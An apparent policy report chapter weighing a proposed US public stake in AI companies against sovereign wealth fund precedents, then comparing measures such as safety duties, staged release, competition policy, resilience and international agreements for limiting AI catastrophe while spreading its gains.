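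Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not propose a public shareholding, although Sanders's bill lists Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, among supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. He would start by measuring job losses, then offer insurance to people who have to take lower-paid work and tax breaks to employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would consider a basic income, possibly funded by taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes. He also mentions universal capital accounts but does not say who would supply the capital.

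Amodei's approach avoids taking property to solve a problem that may never arise. But he also warns that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. If so, a government that waited for proof of lasting job losses would be trying to tax AI companies when they were richest and best able to resist. Taking a small stake now and planning for later taxes would be safer than doing either alone.

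Americans seem open to public ownership. In a July 2026 poll, nearly seven in ten backed a transfer of shares from AI companies. That support has not yet been tested by an opposition campaign like the one against California's billionaire tax.

### Lessons from Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Both created funds to turn income from oil, which will run out, into investments that can last indefinitely.

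| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Sanders's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | The state's net income from oil and gas | Newly issued shares in AI companies |
| Investments | Worldwide mix of assets | Shares, bonds and property outside Norway | AI companies |
| Yearly payout | 5% of average value over five years | About 3% of value over time | Up to 5% of average value over one year |
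| Who receives it | Residents and the state budget | The state budget | Whoever Congress chooses, including through direct payments |
| Protection | The constitution protects the principal, but not the dividend | A law and a broad agreement among parties | An ordinary law |

Alaska's experience shows that protecting a fund's principal does not guarantee the payments from it. Politicians cannot spend the principal without amending the state constitution, but the legislature decides each year how much to pay residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for these payments, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Payments were $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's fund would have even weaker protection, since Congress would decide each year how to use the money and could abolish the fund by passing another law.

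Norway uses its fund to support public services and does not send cheques to citizens. Governments have mostly kept to the spending rule since 2001. Parliament could change the rule at any time, but it has lasted because the main parties accept it. Another country could adopt the same rule quickly, but building that agreement among its parties would take longer.

The blogger Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind such funds. Oil in the ground usually belongs to the state before anyone extracts it, so Alaska and Norway did not have to take it from shareholders. Sanders answers that AI is also a public resource, because developers trained their models on books, art, code and conversations that hundreds of millions of people created. This is a reasonable argument for some payment, but it doesn't show that half is the right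 share. Engineers, investors and chipmakers contributed too, and many people whose work was used for training have never lived in the United States.

### Too much money in one industry

Alaska and Norway spread their money across thousands of companies, whereas Sanders's fund would hold only AI shares. His office argues that if the shares lost value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would lose no money spent on the shares, but the fund would shrink. If AI shares halved in value, a 4 percent payout would drop from $820 to $410 per person. Because the bill averages the fund's value over a single year, the fall would reduce payouts much sooner than in Alaska.

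Concentrating the fund in AI shares also has an advantage, because they should do best if machines replace many workers and worst if AI disappoints, in which case most people would still have wages. The fund would pay each person about $8,200 if it grew tenfold in the first case, and about $165 if it lost four fifths of its value in the second. A fund meant to insure people against losing their jobs should therefore own some AI shares. But it shouldn't be a government's main source of money for schools or pensions, which people need in both cases.

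The insurance works only if the fund owns the companies that succeed. Sanders's bill would add American companies as they grew, which is better than choosing a few today. But critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to drive companies out of the country. The bill would still treat a company that moved abroad as American if its old shareholders kept most of the shares, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it kept doing substantial business there. These rules would not cover a new company founded in London or Toronto.

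### Control of the companies

Half of the votes would let Sanders's commission block decisions but not make them alone. But if a company later bought back shares from private owners, the fund could gain a majority. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as financial health. Its directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

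Whether this is the bill's main benefit or its main danger depends on how far one trusts the government. The American Action Forum expects companies to seek contracts through political connections, and to use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It also doubts that the bill's ban on coordinating rival companies would work, because directors with identical instructions would sit on all their boards. American presidents have recently removed members of other independent commissions despite laws meant to protect them, so the commission's independence might not last either. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole charge of powerful AI.

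The public could hold non-voting shares, which would pay the same dividends as voting shares without giving politicians a seat on the board. Norway takes a middle course by letting its fund vote but limiting it to 10 percent of the voting shares in any one company. But non-voting shares would leave the power of the companies' current owners untouched, which matters if the aim is to keep the distribution of wealth open to change.

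### A government that profits from what it regulates

A government that owned AI shares would lose money when it restricted AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would then have a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of an OpenAI model. News that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake came six days after Washington delayed the release of GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

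The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' profits, because it takes 21 percent of American companies' taxable profits. A 5 percent stake would raise its share by about 4 percentage points (5 percent of the remaining 79), and a 50 percent stake would raise it by almost 40. Share prices also react faster than tax revenue. A strict new rule could reduce the fund's value the same day, and millions of people expecting a payment would notice. How this might affect safety rules depends on who writes them and who manages the shares.

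The opposite danger is that the government might protect companies it partly owns from failure. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, thinks this would probably end in disaster. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect them against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. If he is right, a company that gives away 5 percent of its shares may gain more from the deal than the public does.

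### Compensation

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. If courts treated Sanders's tax as a taking, the government might have to compensate shareholders for their losses, and the public would gain nothing at first from a $7 trillion purchase at market prices. Congress has broad powers to tax, and the bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity. But judges might disregard that label and treat the levy as a direct tax, which the Constitution requires to be divided among the states by population. That would hardly be workable for company shares.

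Existing government stakes don't settle the question, because the companies received something in return. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each. The government could make similar bargains with AI companies that want public land, electricity or research money. Such stakes would probably be much smaller than 50 percent, but they would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

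### People in other countries

An American fund would pay Americans, although AI companies have customers and affect workers all over the world. If a $7 trillion fund paid out 4 percent a year to everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $34 a year. That would be a small supplement in the United States but several weeks' income for some of the world's poorest people. Windfall Clause payments could go abroad, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider one of its main advantages over most taxes.

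Other governments can't tax American companies' shares as Sanders proposes, but they can buy them. Norway's fund already owns part of Nvidia and Microsoft. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has called for a dividend fund, but a fund that held only British companies would leave out most of the industry. Buying 1 percent of the companies in Sanders's bill would cost about $140 billion. A rich country could borrow that much, but most poor countries could not, and their workers have the fewest other ways to share in the gains.

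## Can the same rules limit catastrophe and spread the benefits?

A public stake in AI companies would share out their profits, but the government would then lose money whenever it restricted those companies. Other policies create similar conflicts. Safety rules can limit AI's benefits to fewer people, and wider access can give more people dangerous tools.

### Where the two aims conflict

Safety rules tend to favour large companies because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $50 million spends 40 percent.

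Something similar happened when the European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, within a week, they were using 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

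A licence to build AI could protect established companies even more, since nobody could compete without one. California's legislature tried to avoid this in a 2025 law on advanced AI by reserving the strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As a result, a small company that builds a dangerous model would not face those duties.

Releasing a model's weights lets people adapt it cheaply, but the developer can't control what they do with it. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, adapted one of Meta's Llama models to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, had built a military intelligence tool from another Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them.

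Limits on access can exclude poor countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips, partly to keep them from China. The rule would have let 18 partners buy freely and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 chips each over three years. None of the 18 was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Small orders would not have counted towards the cap, so a university could still have bought chips, but a country that wanted several large data centres would have needed American permission. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect.

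Japan's tobacco industry is a useful precedent for the effect of state ownership on regulation. By law, the Japanese government must own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and the finance ministry holds the shares and supervises the industry. When parliament restricted smoking in restaurants in 2018, it exempted more than half of them. The shareholding was not the only reason, since restaurant owners and tobacco farmers also lobbied against a stricter law.

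The two aims are sometimes compatible. According to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued at a November 2026 AI safety summit, held by Barbados and the UN in Bridgetown, that a country unable to understand and regulate AI can't protect its people. Training engineers to test foreign models for dangerous faults would serve both aims, because those engineers can also adapt the models for local clinics.

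### Protective technology before dangerous technology

In *Differential Technology Development*, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and other funders change the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. In biology, they might fund vaccines, safer laboratory equipment, or harmless organisms for researchers to study in place of dangerous ones.

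The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a dangerous technology is five years away, a defence against it is eight years away, and each year between the two carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 6 percent. If extra funding brings the defence forward by two years, the total risk falls to 2 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by two years would reduce the risk by the same amount, but people would also wait longer for any benefits it brings.

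The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies are protective. When Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed freon around 1930, it looked like an ideal substitute for the poisonous gases used in early refrigerators, but it later damaged the ozone layer. An alternative may also look safer only because few people have tried it. Suppose two rival technologies each have a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and everyone uses one of them without trouble. In Gans's model, where people discover harms only through use, the chance that the used technology is harmful falls to zero, while its untested rival's stays at 30 percent. A regulator who then moved everyone to the rival would increase the risk of harm.

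This is a good reason not to choose one design of AI for the whole economy, but a weaker objection to funding things whose effects people already understand, such as disease monitoring, ventilation and software repairs. These would be useful even if the feared technology never arrived, and a government can pay for them without banning anything.

### Widening access in stages

Under staged release, a developer starts with a few users and admits more as evidence of safety accumulates. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because it feared people would use it to write convincing fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

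A formula from Gans's paper shows how much a quiet first stage should reassure people. If they start with a probability *p* that a technology is harmful, and a share *s* of its eventual users try it without any sign of harm, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

If *p* starts at 30 percent, a trial covering a tenth of eventual use lowers it only to 28 percent, and a trial covering half lowers it to 18 percent. The formula assumes that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of people using the technology. Developers can learn more from a small group if they monitor it closely.

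Competitors may not wait for a staged release to finish. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two recent graduates published their own copy of it, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing time. The biggest models now cost far more to copy, but rivals still catch up. The delay is useful only if people use it to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model can break into. Staged release also lets the developer decide who benefits first. If it starts with its biggest customers, rich companies get a head start, so regulators could require it to include public hospitals and universities from several countries in the first stage.

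### Competition with common safety duties

Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical defence against the concentration of wealth and power. He worries that governments, under pressure from foreign rivals, will exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then buy companies in industries such as energy and logistics, and partner with their countries' security agencies. In his scenario, they could punish a country by cutting off the AI that its businesses depend on.

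Competition authorities can block acquisitions and stop a dominant supplier from shutting out its customers' rivals. This would lower prices and pass more of the gains to users. But the effect on ownership could be small. When a company splits in two, its shareholders usually receive shares in both halves, so their wealth may hardly change.

More competition can also make companies careless. Suppose two companies share a market worth $1 billion in profit, and safety tests cost each of them $100 million. If only one company skips the tests, it launches earlier and takes 70 percent of the market, and accidents cost each company an expected $75 million. If both skip them, accidents cost each an expected $150 million.

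| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $400 million | $125 million |
| Company skips the tests | $625 million | $350 million |

Each company earns $225 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and earn $350 million each, although each would earn $400 million if both tested. A fine of more than $225 million would make testing the better choice for each. A legal duty to test also means the companies don't need an agreement among themselves to delay their products, and such an agreement might break competition law. The duty and the fine work only if regulators can detect skipped tests and fine every serious competitor, including foreign ones.

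### Institutions that can absorb the change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give institutions and social resilience a larger role. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They object to the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to both AI executives and critics who focus on slowing AI down. They also object to treating today's institutions as fixed and limiting technology to fit them.

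Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want to examine whether regulators could speed up trials, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they also want society to get better at withstanding misuse. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

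Their argument is strong where many organisations have similar models. If nine developers' models refuse a dangerous request and a tenth doesn't, the nine refusals won't stop a determined attacker, who can use the tenth. Faster vaccine production would help whichever model the attacker used, and would also help in a natural epidemic. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

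The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so ownership of an AI company could pay for protection against AI, but much of the money depends on the company's success.

The most serious objection to relying on resilience comes from people who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes their view that once such a system pursues goals incompatible with human interests, nobody could regain control of it. Hospitals and backup power stations would then be of little use. The paper also describes experts who think the first country with superintelligence could easily overcome every other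 country's defences, which would make resilience inadequate too.

Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience alongside other defences, such as work on making AI systems do what people intend. They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. But they acknowledge rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, and test results like these can go out of date within months. Resilience is therefore a good defence against misuse and accidents, but a poor substitute for preventing the development of a system that nobody could stop.

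Reform carries its own risks. In a blog post, *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) grants that organisations in a hurry sometimes remove controls they later find they needed, but argues that people will start using AI anyway, so leaving old rules alone isn't a neutral choice. A regulator could try a faster drug-trial procedure alongside the old one before replacing it.

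### What existing rules and talks provide

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm. It presumes a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same figure Sanders's bill uses. Developers must test such models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report major incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide sales. The Act gives small companies some help with compliance, including priority access to regulatory sandboxes, but it doesn't give anyone a share of AI profits.

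In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, neither of which can order a company or government to do anything. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice.

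In Bridgetown, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The benefits were addressed mostly in a separate appeal from the summit, which called for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give each country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

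At the UN's annual meeting in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to see the negotiations through (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

The Paris Call, a declaration of 9 November 2026, is more specific (full text in Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also promise to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful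 requests, but want to preserve the benefits of open weights.

Governments promise protected channels for whistleblowers and recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes harm across borders. The declaration calls AI that is "widely available to all" a shared interest, but commits nobody to provide money or computing power. It comes closest to sharing benefits with a public collection of test methods and results, which could spare poorer countries some of the cost of evaluating models themselves.

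*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories and notes that the declaration sets no common limits on risk. The Dutch government's list includes three more countries, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omits the company Sakana AI. The extra countries may have joined later, since the declaration is still open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

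The United States has relied more on company promises. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump gathered technology executives in September to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres warned the same month that isolated, voluntary pauses wouldn't work if nobody could verify them.

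The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but the two governments have published no limits on what companies may build.

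| | Requirements on risk | Provision for benefits | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Help for small companies | Developers that offer models in the EU |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | Shared evidence and a voice for every country | Nobody |
| Guterres's framework | Safety measures, testing and oversight, if countries agree | Separate appeals for investment and shared chips | Nobody yet |
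| Paris Call | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure and information sharing | Shared test methods and results | Signatories, by promise only |
| US-China talks | An incident channel, but no published limits | None announced | The two governments, without a treaty |

Of the measures in the table, only the AI Act imposes legally enforceable duties, and they contain almost nothing about who profits. Countries that want both safety and a share of the gains will have to combine several measures.

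### Six measures compared

| Measure | Lowers catastrophic risk? | Spreads gains? | Can be undone? | Needs international agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for the most dangerous models | Yes, if enforced | No | Yes | Partly |
| Protective technology first | Yes, if chosen well | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Staged release | Yes, for a time | Partly | Until weights are public | Partly |
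| Competition with common safety duties | Uncertain | Partly | Slowly | Partly |
| Resilience and institutional reform | Yes, for misuse and accidents | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Non-voting public shares | No | Yes | Legally easy, politically hard | No |

Safety duties reduce risk directly by making developers find and fix dangerous faults. Protective technology and resilience limit the harm when those duties fail. Staged release works only until a rival offers something similar to everyone. Public shares don't make a model safer. The effect of competition on risk is uncertain because shared safety duties reduce the temptation to skip tests, but having more developers increases the chance that one will make a serious mistake.

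Shares spread gains well because they pay people who neither use AI nor work with it, although an American fund would mainly help Americans. Better hospitals and schools also help people without savings. A new vaccine protects people who can't afford it if enough others take it, but its profits may go to a few patent holders. Staged release eventually widens access and competition lowers prices, but neither gives most people any ownership. Safety duties don't widen access or lower prices, and costly ones could keep new companies out.

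Some measures are easier to reverse than others. A parliament can repeal a safety duty, and a funder can stop supporting a technology, though it can't withdraw research it has already published. A government can undo most institutional reforms while people still know how to run the old procedures. A developer can cut off its customers but can't recall weights people have downloaded. Competition cases take years to reverse. The United States broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, and by 2006 one of the resulting companies had bought AT&T and several of the others. A government could sell its AI shares in a day, but voters who received dividends from them would probably object.

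A country can pay for vaccines, strengthen its hospitals or buy shares on its own, and other countries may benefit from the vaccines too. A government with a large market can also impose safety duties alone, as the EU has done. But it can't regulate a model that a foreign company never offers there, even if the model causes harm there. Staged release and common duties for competitors face the same problem, so they need agreement among at least the countries with leading developers.

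### A new model for biology

Suppose a company trains a model that can find promising drugs in days instead of years. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

Safety duties would come first, because the company needs to test the model for misuse and secure its weights before giving outsiders access. But the EU's rules for the most powerful models might not apply. They cover general-purpose models, and specialised ones often need far less computing power to train. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU threshold. A biology rule would therefore have to depend on what a model can do as well as on how much computing power its training used.

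The company could also make the model itself less dangerous. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its biology model Evo 2, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. It then released the weights openly. Leaving out the data reduces the risk while keeping many benefits, though someone who has the missing data could train the model further on it.

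Suppose this isn't enough, and releasing the new model to everyone would save 100,000 lives a year but carry a 1 percent annual chance of an outbreak that kills 20 million people. Restricting it to approved laboratories would still save 80,000 lives a year and cut the chance to 0.2 percent. Each year, the restriction would mean 20,000 more deaths from lost cures but prevent an average of 160,000 deaths from outbreaks. If the original chance were 0.1 percent and fell by the same proportion, the restriction would prevent only 16,000 outbreak deaths a year on average, and open release would save more lives. The developer would need good evidence about misuse to know which case it faced, and a government worried about extinction might still choose the restriction in both.

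Some of the approved laboratories should be in poor countries, where researchers are more likely to study diseases that rich customers don't have. These laboratories could use the model through a secure connection, without copying its weights. During this stage, governments could pay for faster diagnostic tests and vaccines, and require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. If the checks work and nobody finds serious misuse, the developer could open the less dangerous functions, such as predicting a drug's side effects, to everyone and keep the rest restricted.

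More drug candidates won't help patients if nobody can test them. If the model raises the number of promising candidates from 10 to 100 a year, but hospitals can run trials for only 20, at most twice as many drugs will reach patients as before. Doubling the number of trials would then do more good than doubling the number of candidates. Regulators could speed up testing by approving one trial design for several drugs, like the one British researchers used to test Covid-19 treatments together.

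To keep prices down, a competition authority could stop the company from buying its main rivals, while a common rule required all of them to check their users. Even so, a patent could keep a new drug expensive for years, so governments that fund the research could make low prices in poor countries a condition of the funding. A public fund that owned shares in the company would return some of the profit to taxpayers, but it should also own shares in many other companies, so that suspending one biology model would hardly change anyone's dividend.

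If another developer published the weights of an equally capable model, restricting the original model would no longer prevent much misuse, but the DNA checks, vaccines and hospitals would still help.
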